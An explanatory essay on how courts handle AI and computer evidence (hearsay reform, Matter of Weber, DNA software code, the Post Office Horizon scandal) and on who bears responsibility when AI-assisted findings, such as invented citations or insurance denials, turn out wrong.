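Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the committee started from the wrong rule. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of his article. Bellin agrees that Rule 702 can handle experts who use AI, but he thinks no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would normally keep it out. Bellin would therefore expand the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI.

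Courts would still admit some of those statements, because hearsay law has many exceptions. Bellin considers the exceptions surprisingly well suited to separating good AI evidence from bad. One advantage of the proposal is that judges use hearsay law every day, and most can see the problem with "ChatGPT told me" without a hearing on how neural networks work.

But the exceptions were made for people. One of them admits records that a business makes routinely, unless the opponent shows they are untrustworthy. An insurer that scores every claim for fraud might argue that each score is such a record. Unless courts read the exception narrowly, they would then admit the scores without anyone having measured how often they are wrong.

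Furman reports the committee's own doubt, which is that hearsay law exists to bring the speaker into court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's approach can survive this objection, since courts also exclude the statements of people who have died. But the objection does show that hearsay law offers no obvious way to improve good AI evidence. A party can call a neighbour to testify about the neighbour's statement, but to support a chatbot's statement it needs an expert and some tests, which brings the case back to Rule 702.

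Bellin would also need to define what counts as AI, which the committee found difficult. Changing the hearsay rule also wouldn't extend the Sixth Amendment. A defendant could object to an AI finding as hearsay, but if an exception applied, the finding would be admitted and the defendant would still have no constitutional right to confront anyone about it. Neither reform would have helped Robert Williams, because a magistrate may rely on hearsay when issuing an arrest warrant.

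### The expert who checked his figures with Copilot

A New York judge once questioned an AI system about its evidence. *Matter of Weber* (2024) concerned a family trust whose trustee had kept a rental property in the Bahamas. The beneficiary argued that the trustee should have sold it and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, calculated the cost of the delay and testified that he had cross-checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot.

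Ranson could not remember what he had typed into Copilot, name the sources it had used or explain how it worked. So the judge, Jonathan Schopf, asked Copilot on three court computers what $250,000 invested in a particular Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. It returned $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. When he asked whether its calculations were reliable enough for court, it replied that experts should always verify them.

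The three answers differ by only about 0.3%, which would hardly matter in a dispute over damages. But once the prices and dividends are settled, the calculation has one right answer, and a spreadsheet would have given it all three times. The judge's experiment can't show that Ranson's own check was wrong, because nobody knew what Ranson had asked. The missing prompt damaged his evidence more than the differing totals did. Copilot's modest reply isn't evidence for or against its reliability, since a worse system could have produced the same words.

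Judge Schopf rejected the damages calculation, which had other weaknesses, such as leaving out taxes and fees. He also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it, and that the court should first hold a hearing on its reliability. His ruling doesn't bind other courts, since his court deals with wills and trusts in one county.

The case supplies most of what a cross-examiner needs to ask:

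1. *What exactly did you type, and do you have the exchange?* An expert who kept nothing, as Ranson had, can't show that the check took place as described.
2. *Which product and version did you use, and on what date?* Without this nobody can repeat the test, and published error rates may belong to a different version.
3. *What did it have in front of it?* Copilot may have worked from the expert's own figures, a web page or nothing but its training.
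4. *How many times did you ask?* An expert who asked six times and reported the answer that agreed with him has proved very little.
5. *Had you written down your own figure first?* The other side should ask for the dated file.
6. *How often is this tool wrong on questions like this one, and how do you know?* "It is widely used" does not answer this.
7. *What did you check by other means?* A sum is easy to redo, so there is little excuse for not having done it.
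8. *If Copilot had disagreed with you, what would you have done?*

The last question is the most awkward for a witness who describes the AI as only a cross-check. If he would have kept his own figure whatever Copilot produced, the check added nothing, and his lawyer should not have mentioned it. If he would have changed the figure, his opinion depended on Copilot, and he has to defend its reliability. A careful expert can give the good answer that he would have gone through both calculations to find the difference. He should then be able to show the jury his own calculation.

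Some of these questions are risky to ask for the first time in front of a jury, because a well-prepared expert will look better after answering them. In federal civil cases, a lawyer can usually ask them at a deposition before trial. The expert's written report must also disclose the facts or data the expert considered, which should often include the AI output. But the federal rules also protect drafts of the report from disclosure. An expert who had a model write the first draft may argue that the exchange with the model is itself a draft, and a court will have to decide whether to treat it as a draft or as facts or data the expert considered.

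### Who may inspect DNA software

Cross-examination is of limited use when the witness doesn't know how the software works. Defendants have fought for years to inspect the programs that interpret DNA mixtures. When several people have touched a gun, a sample from it contains a mixture of their DNA, with parts missing. The software calculates how much more probable that mixture is if the defendant contributed than if a stranger did. In *United States v. Gissantaner* (2021), that ratio was 49 million.

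Analysts used the program STRmix on a mixture of three people's DNA from a gun, in which Daniel Gissantaner's supposed share was 7%. PCAST had accepted such software only where the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. A trial judge excluded the result, but the appeals court reversed her, relying on the program's wide use and on published validation studies that had also covered small contributions.

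Many laboratories had tested the program behind Gissantaner's result, but even well-known programs can disagree. In the 2016 trial of Nick Hillary for the murder of a boy in northern New York, STRmix's result favoured the prosecution by a factor of about 300,000, while TrueAllele's showed no statistical support for a match. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had not validated the program on its own equipment, and he later acquitted Hillary.

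Courts have disagreed about whether the defence may read the source code, the instructions that programmers write. Mark Perlin, who created TrueAllele, argued that tests of the program's results show whether it works, and that inspecting its 170,000 lines would be pointless. At ten lines an hour,

170,000 / 10 = 17,000 hours,

or about eight and a half working years. (Nobody would have to read all of it at that speed, since an expert can go straight to the parts that matter.)

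| Case | What the court decided |
|---|---|
| *Commonwealth v. Foley* (Pennsylvania, 2012) | TrueAllele was admissible. Scientists could validate it without the code |
| *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (California, 2015) | The code was a trade secret, and the defence had not shown that it needed it |
| *People v. Wakefield* (New York, 2022) | TrueAllele was admissible without disclosure. The code was not a witness whom the defendant could confront |
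| *United States v. Johnson* (federal court in New York, 2016) | The city's laboratory had to give the defence the code of its own program, FST |
| *State v. Pickett* (New Jersey, 2021) | The defence could inspect TrueAllele's code under a protective order |
| *United States v. Ellis* (federal court in Pennsylvania, 2021) | The defence could inspect TrueAllele's code |

The judges who refused to order disclosure of the source code had a fair point that testing a program on hundreds of known mixtures reveals more about its accuracy than reading its code does. A company that loses its trade secrets also has less reason to develop better software. But the argument from testing assumes that the program tested was the same one used in the case.

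*Johnson* shows how that assumption can fail. Nathaniel Adams, the defence's expert, read the FST code and found that in some circumstances it dropped data from its calculations without telling the user. The laboratory had added this function after validating the program. It maintained that the change made little difference, but without the code the defence could not have known to ask about it. STRmix has had coding faults too, one of which affected 60 cases in Queensland.

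A protective order with reasonable terms looks like the best answer for programs of this kind, because it lets an expert read the code without letting a competitor copy it. In *Pickett*, the developer had wanted defence experts to accept $1 million in liability if they mishandled the material.

Source code is less useful for challenging a large AI model than for challenging earlier software, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and a defence expert would learn very little from reading them. The expert needs to be able to run the model on cases with known answers, which is probably why the draft note to Rule 707 mentions research licences.

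### England and the presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. In 1984, Parliament required prosecutors to prove that a computer had been operating properly before they could use its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this burdensome and thought most computer errors were either obvious or due to bad data entry. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999, and the older presumption for mechanical instruments took its place.

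At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu that recorded what each branch should have in its till. When the money didn't match, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster, who ran the branch, responsible. Courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015 in cases that relied on Horizon, and the Post Office itself had prosecuted about 700 of them.

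Seema Misra ran a Post Office branch in Surrey whose accounts were short by about £74,000. Before her trial in 2010, her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data on faults in the Horizon system, and judges refused. Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, gave evidence about Horizon for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra of theft, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that Jenkins had known of bugs in Horizon and had not disclosed them. Jenkins later told a public inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert's duties to him.

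To displace the presumption, Misra needed evidence that Horizon had gone wrong. Fujitsu had that evidence in its records, including a log of known errors. The applicant who ranked 140th has the same difficulty proving that no recruiter read his application. Hundreds of sub-postmasters had to sue together to get a High Court ruling, in December 2019, that bugs could have caused the shortfalls and that the early version of Horizon was not remotely robust. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction and 38 others in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024.

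The presumption was only one cause. The Post Office also failed to disclose what existing law required it to disclose, and a better rule would not have made it honest. But the presumption let a prosecutor win by default without saying anything.

Bringing back the 1984 rule would create new problems, since almost every case now includes a text message or a phone record. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall proposed a compromise. A party relying on a computer would first disclose its error logs, audits and security records, so Misra would have received the log. The party would have to prove that the system was reliable only if these records gave reason for doubt.

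In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption that computers work properly, with text messages and similar routine material in mind. The call closed that April with the presumption still in force. AI makes any replacement harder to word. The Post Office's Horizon system was faulty when it showed a false shortfall, but a face recognition system that picks the wrong man may be working as its developers built it, with the error rate they expected. If the new law requires only that the computer was "working properly", a prosecutor could truthfully say that it was.

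## Who answers when the finding was wrong

Sub-postmasters went to prison over shortfalls that existed only in Horizon, and for years nobody at the Post Office or Fujitsu paid anything for it. Responsibility is easier to trace when an AI system invents a source, because sooner or later somebody looks for the source and can't find it. Five such cases came to light or reached a decision between January 2025 and January 2026, and the people who signed fared very differently:

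| Who signed | What happened to them | On what basis | Cost to the institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeff Hancock, expert witness for Minnesota's attorney general | The judge refused to consider his evidence | Expert evidence has to be credible, and he had signed under penalty of perjury | The state lost one of its two experts |
| Sarah Forey, trainee barrister in London | £2,000 in costs and a referral to her regulator | Wasted-costs rules and professional duties | The law centre that hired her also paid £2,000 |
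| Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, US federal judges | No reported discipline, but Wingate later lost the case | An appeals court's power to reassign cases | Little beyond staff time |
| Deloitte, consulting firm | Repaid the last instalment of its fee | Its agreement with the client | Part of a fee of A$440,000 |
| Craig Guildford, chief constable of West Midlands Police | Retired under political pressure | No specific rule | Long inquiries into the force |

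No AI company appears to have paid anything in any of them.

### What the signatories did

Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation, gave evidence in a dispute over a Minnesota law against political deepfakes. According to Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025), he drafted it with GPT-4o and typed "cite" in brackets wherever he meant to add a reference. GPT-4o replaced these placeholders with references, including one that should have been to his own article, and he didn't notice.

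The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's order in *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) records that two of the articles Hancock cited did not exist and a third had the wrong authors. He usually checks the references in his academic papers with software, but he had not done so here. Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the mistake was innocent and that his claims might well be right, but she excluded his evidence because he had sworn to it. She also reminded the attorney general's lawyers that they had a personal duty to check what they filed, and suggested that they might now have to ask witnesses whether they had used AI. The state won that stage of the case on other grounds, so losing his evidence did it little harm.

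Courts have been no more lenient since. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026) reports that a federal court in Tacoma excluded another expert in August 2026 for citing invented articles, a month after sanctioning the lawyer in the same case for "dozens of inaccurate factual and legal citations".

Forey had signed a claim against Haringey council on behalf of a man who needed temporary housing. It cited five cases that did not exist. When the council's solicitor asked for copies, the law centre replied with a letter dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors". The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) does not establish that she used AI, which she denied. The judges thought that she had either cited fake cases on purpose or used AI and falsely denied it, and that either would be contempt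 of court. They chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior and partly because such proceedings could not deal with possible failures by the people who had trained and supervised her. They referred the law centre's chief executive to his regulator as well.

The "cosmetic errors" letter was sent from the account of a paralegal, Sunnelah Hussain, and the first judge to hear the case had no reason to doubt that she wrote it. Internal emails later showed that Forey had drafted it and that Hussain's boss had told her to send it after changing "me" to "we". The High Court found Hussain blameless. Without those emails, Hussain, the least powerful person involved, would have had only her own word as evidence of what happened.

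The court decided a second case along with Forey's. A businessman claiming £89.4 million from a Qatari bank had done his own legal research with AI, and his solicitor put it in a witness statement. Eighteen of the 45 citations in the documents were to cases that did not exist, and one fake decision bore the name of the judge dealing with the application. The solicitor had not used AI himself, but the court held that lawyers must check AI research they take from others as they must their own. It also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that at future hearings it would ask what they had done to prevent such failures.

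Judges have been treated more leniently. Wingate (2025) explained in a letter that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on a draft order about Mississippi's ban on diversity programmes, and that the court had published the draft by mistake. In a second case, FedScoop reported that Judge Neals blamed an intern who had used ChatGPT without permission. Between them, the two orders misquoted a state law, named people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

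Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use* quotes Wingate as first telling the parties that "no further explanation is warranted". After Senator Charles Grassley wrote to both judges, Wingate said he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk. A second clerk now reviews every draft, and staff attach a printout of every case cited. Neals banned his clerks and interns from drafting with AI. Neither judge could be sued for damages over his rulings, because American judges are immune from such claims. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an appeals court threw out an injunction Wingate had granted in the Mississippi case and ordered a new judge for it.

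Grassley argued in a speech that a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal, so a judge shouldn't be able to blame a clerk (full text in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*). He is right about the double standard, though the checks Wingate introduced will probably do more good than a fine would have.

Deloitte's case is the only one of the five in which the institution itself signed. Deloitte had reviewed the computer system that Australia uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. An academic noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from the court case that had ended Robodebt. Deloitte published a corrected version that disclosed its use of GPT-4o, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations still stood. That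 may be true, but a reader who has found invented sources has little reason to trust the rest. Neither Deloitte nor the department publicly named anyone as responsible.

After the imaginary football match and Guildford's wrong explanations to MPs, the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him. Only the region's elected police and crime commissioner could dismiss him. He retired in January 2026. The match was only a small part of the case against him. Of the five cases, his is the clearest example of a leader being held responsible for work that others did.

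### Why an invented citation is an easy case

Anyone can check whether a citation is real. The businessman's solicitor could have looked up all 45 in an hour and a half, at two minutes each. The duty to check was old and clear, and the High Court pointed out that lawyers can search the National Archives' database of judgments. So a court can blame the signatory without deciding how the AI works, how good it usually is, or whether the citation affected the result.

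Suppose an AI system estimates a 4% chance that a shadow on a scan is cancer. The doctor sends the patient home, and the shadow turns out to be cancer. If the estimate is accurate, one in 25 such patients will have cancer, so this can happen without a mistake by the system or the doctor. The patient would need the results of a few hundred similar scans to show that the estimate was wrong. The doctor could not have looked up the right answer. She could have repeated the analysis herself, but reviewers who overrule a good system often make the result worse.

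A court would normally ask whether a reasonably competent doctor would have done the same. This test works well once a profession has settled habits. But nobody can yet say how a competent doctor would respond to an output of 4% from a tool that hospitals adopted last spring and the vendor has updated twice since.

Invented citations also tend to come to light because the other side's lawyers look them up. Grassley worried that the same errors might never have been discovered if they had affected someone too poor to hire a lawyer. People affected by a wrong score usually have no lawyer to check it.

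### A doctor with ninety seconds

Philosophers and social scientists have proposed several accounts of who is to blame in the harder cases. They are easiest to compare using an example. An insurer employs a doctor to sign denials and expects 40 an hour, or 90 seconds each. An AI system recommends refusing a back operation because it found no record that the patient had tried physiotherapy first. The record is on page 31 of a file that takes 15 minutes to read. The doctor signs a statement that she has reviewed the case. The patient goes without the operation and suffers permanent nerve damage.

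In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish published an article on what she called the *moral crumple zone*. The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. In an automated system, Elish argued, a human operator with little control over it can end up absorbing the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The usual example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had switched off the emergency braking that the manufacturer had built in. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, whom investigators found had been distracted by her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. (Uber settled with the victim's family.)

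Much of this fits the doctor. She did not choose the system or the quota, and if the case reaches the newspapers, the insurer can announce that she no longer works there. Her successor will have the same 90 seconds. But she had more control than the idea of a crumple zone suggests, because she could have opened the file, missed her target or complained in writing. She also signed a false statement about what she had done. It seems fair to blame her for that statement, but much less fair to blame her alone for the nerve damage.

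The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a *responsibility gap* in 2004. When a machine learns, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, so it may be unfair to hold any of them responsible. Robert Sparrow similarly argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, it would be unjust to hold the programmer, the commander or the machine responsible. *The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) summarises two replies. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, arguing that the ways people already hold each other responsible can be extended to new technology. Peter Königs thinks that proponents of the gap have not specified when it would arise and have overstated the harm it would do.

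A manager gave the doctor only 90 seconds to review this file. Anyone could have predicted that a doctor would miss page 31 in that time, so there is no gap in accountability, even if perhaps nobody could have predicted that the system would miss the page too.

The argument is stronger if the insurer had tested the system, found that it missed one record in a hundred, and given the doctor all the time she needed. Suppose she read the whole file but misread page 31, a faint scan that anyone might have misread. Then perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the patient is just as badly hurt. Compensation doesn't have to depend on blame, however. New Zealand compensates people for injuries from medical treatment without requiring them to prove that anyone was at fault.

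Walton, an independent researcher who runs a company that builds AI systems, asks instead who made the value judgments behind a decision. In his example, a recruiter uses a system that ranks applicants by how likely they are to become a "high performer". She can override it, and the firm can name her as responsible. But nobody asked whether "high performer", as the firm's old hiring records define it, is what this job needs. Walton distinguishes controlling a system from setting the standard it applies, and argues that blame runs "downhill" to the person the firm can most easily replace.

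Somebody at the insurer decided that a missing record should count as treatment the patient never had, and somebody decided that a certain number of wrong denials was acceptable for the sake of speed. On Walton's own terms, this is misdirected blame rather than a true gap, because identifiable people made those choices and someone else is being blamed. His account is the most useful of these for the doctor's case because it leads to the people who could change the quota.

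It has weaknesses too. Every employee works within standards that somebody else set, and part of the point of a medical licence is that its holder should refuse to apply a bad one. A court would also struggle to decide how much of a patient's injury to attribute to a default setting. Jannik Zeiser, whose 2024 account Walton discusses, proposes a requirement that is easier to test. He asks that the person deciding be in a position to endorse the values built into the system. Walton rightly objects that being able to endorse a standard is not the same as having decided on it, but an auditor can at least ask the doctor whether a missing record should mean refusal. She may well answer that she would telephone the surgeon first, and the insurer would then know that she disagrees with the rule she has been applying 40 times an hour.

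### Dividing the liability

Chiodo and colleagues sort the ways in which human review fails into five groups: faults in the machine, in the workflow, in the interface between person and machine, in the person, and in outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. Only one of the five belongs to the signatory, and even there the examples include fatigue and lack of courage, which a bad workflow can cause. A sensible starting point is to make people answer for what they could have prevented most cheaply:

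| Who | What they should answer for | Main legal routes |
|---|---|---|
| Signatory | Whether they did what their signature states | Professional discipline, perjury rules, negligence |
| Supervisor | Quotas, instructions, and giving work to someone who isn't ready for it | Professional discipline, negligence |
| Institution | Choosing and testing the tool, staffing the review, compensating the person harmed | Employer liability, its own negligence, contract |
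| Developer | Defects, and limitations it knew about and kept quiet | Product liability, contract, discrimination law |

Some supervisors, such as English solicitors, are already professionally accountable for work that others do on their behalf. But a regulator can discipline only the people it licenses, and the manager who set the doctor's quota may not have a licence.

Under employer liability, an employer pays for wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. This helps the patient, because the insurer can pay for lifelong care and the doctor probably can't. But the employer is normally liable only if the employee was at fault. If a court found that the doctor had done all that a careful doctor could do in 90 seconds, the patient would have to show that the insurer was negligent in allowing so little time.

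One large exception is that a city in the United States is not liable for a constitutional violation merely because its employee committed it. The victim has to show that the city's own policy or custom caused the violation, so Detroit's lack of training and rules on face recognition mattered to Robert Williams's case as well as to his arrest. Another exception applies to patients with health insurance through a private employer. Federal law generally limits them to recovering the benefit the plan should have paid, plus sometimes their legal costs. If the doctor's patient has such a plan, the insurer may owe the price of the operation but nothing for the nerve damage.

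Under Colorado's new AI law, courts divide fault between the *developer* of an AI system and the *deployer*, the business that used it, according to how much each was to blame. This applies when the system's output materially influences a decision and somebody sues for discrimination under state law. A developer is liable only if the customer used the system as the developer had intended, advertised or agreed. The developer must also tell customers about the system's known limitations, and one that didn't would presumably receive a larger share of the fault.

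Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000 and the court puts 70% of the fault on the employer and 30% on the vendor, so the vendor owes $30,000. The Act voids any contract clause that would make the employer pay the vendor's share of a discrimination claim, unless the employer misused the product. Both companies may still buy insurance. If the vendor goes bankrupt, the applicant may receive only $70,000, because the Act does not make either company liable for the other's share unless existing law already does.

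The stay on the attorney general's enforcement should not delay this part, since rejected applicants can bring discrimination claims themselves. But the rule wouldn't help the doctor's patient unless the denial was discriminatory. It also divides fault only between businesses, so it doesn't cover the person who signed. That keeps a recruiter from becoming the third defendant, though her employer can still fire her.

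A new EU product liability directive will make more developers liable. EU countries must apply it to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and the maker of a defective product is liable for death, injury or damaged property even if the maker took care. A patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system could use the directive, but someone who wrongly lost her benefits could not, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss.

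### What people do when they might be blamed

Making the doctor personally liable for every wrong decision sounds like a way to make her careful. The effect depends on which mistakes get her into trouble. Let *p* be the probability, as she sees it, that the AI finding is wrong. Let *A* be the penalty for agreeing with a wrong finding and *O* the penalty for overriding a right one. On average, agreeing costs her *p* × *A* and overriding costs her (1 − *p*) × *O*. If she only wants to protect herself, she will override when

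*p* > *O* / (*A* + *O*)

If the penalties for wrongly overriding the AI and wrongly agreeing with it are equal, she overrides whenever she thinks the AI is more likely wrong than right, which is what patients should want if both mistakes do the same harm. If the penalty for wrongly overriding is twice as large, she overrides only when she thinks the chance that the AI is wrong is above two-thirds, so she will sign a finding she thinks is 60% likely to be wrong. If the penalty for wrongly agreeing is twice as large, perhaps because newspapers have been writing about rubber-stamping, the threshold falls to one-third, and she will overturn a finding she thinks is 60% likely to be right.

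Some evidence points to defensive agreement, in which people accept an AI's advice to protect themselves from blame. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and two co-workers asked about 2,000 American adults to judge doctors who had harmed a patient after receiving AI advice. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, people judged the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended something unusual, rejecting it gave doctors no similar protection. The participants read short written scenarios, whereas a real jury hears from experts for days. Still, a doctor who read the study would conclude that agreeing with the AI is usually the safer course.

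Defensive overriding is more likely when only one kind of mistake is discovered. If patients complain about wrong denials and nobody complains about wrong approvals, a frightened doctor can approve everything. The insurer would notice this quickly, but would be much slower to notice a doctor who denied everything the AI recommended denying.

Penalties on signatories can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer on whom a judge had earlier imposed "case-terminating" sanctions over false citations. Such sanctions end the case against the offending side, so the client loses too. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found three lawyers in breach over AI citations but fined only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third had received the brief at the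 last minute and still took responsibility for its errors. It makes sense to reward him for taking responsibility, but if courts also accept late delivery as an excuse, law firms will have a reason to deliver late. An insurer benefits in the same way when a quota leaves its doctor no time to find problems.

Making only the institution pay has the opposite weakness. If the insurer settles every claim and the doctor loses nothing, she has no financial reason to open a file. The insurer can deal with this by running seeded tests and disciplining doctors who sign without looking, but whether it wants to depends on how much wrong denials cost it.

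Suppose the doctor costs $150 an hour. Reading each file for 15 minutes instead of 90 seconds adds 13.5 minutes, or about $34 per denial. If this prevents one wrong denial in every 20 files, the insurer spends about $675 to prevent each one. If only one in ten wrongly denied patients ever complains, an insurer that cares only about money will pay for the extra reading only if each complaint costs it more than $6,750. It will never do so for a $350 blood test if the worst outcome is having to pay the $350 it already owed. In such cases liability for individual mistakes is too weak to change the insurer's behavior, and a regulator would have to fine the insurer for the quota itself.

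Most of these problems would shrink if the signatory and the institution answered for different things. The doctor would answer to her regulator for whether she did what she signed for, regardless of how the patient fared. She would gain nothing by defensively agreeing with the AI or overriding it, and she could protect herself by being honest. The insurer would answer for the patient's injury, even if no one could prove the doctor was careless. If she truthfully wrote "90 seconds, file not opened" on a denial, the insurer would have to decide whether to send it out.
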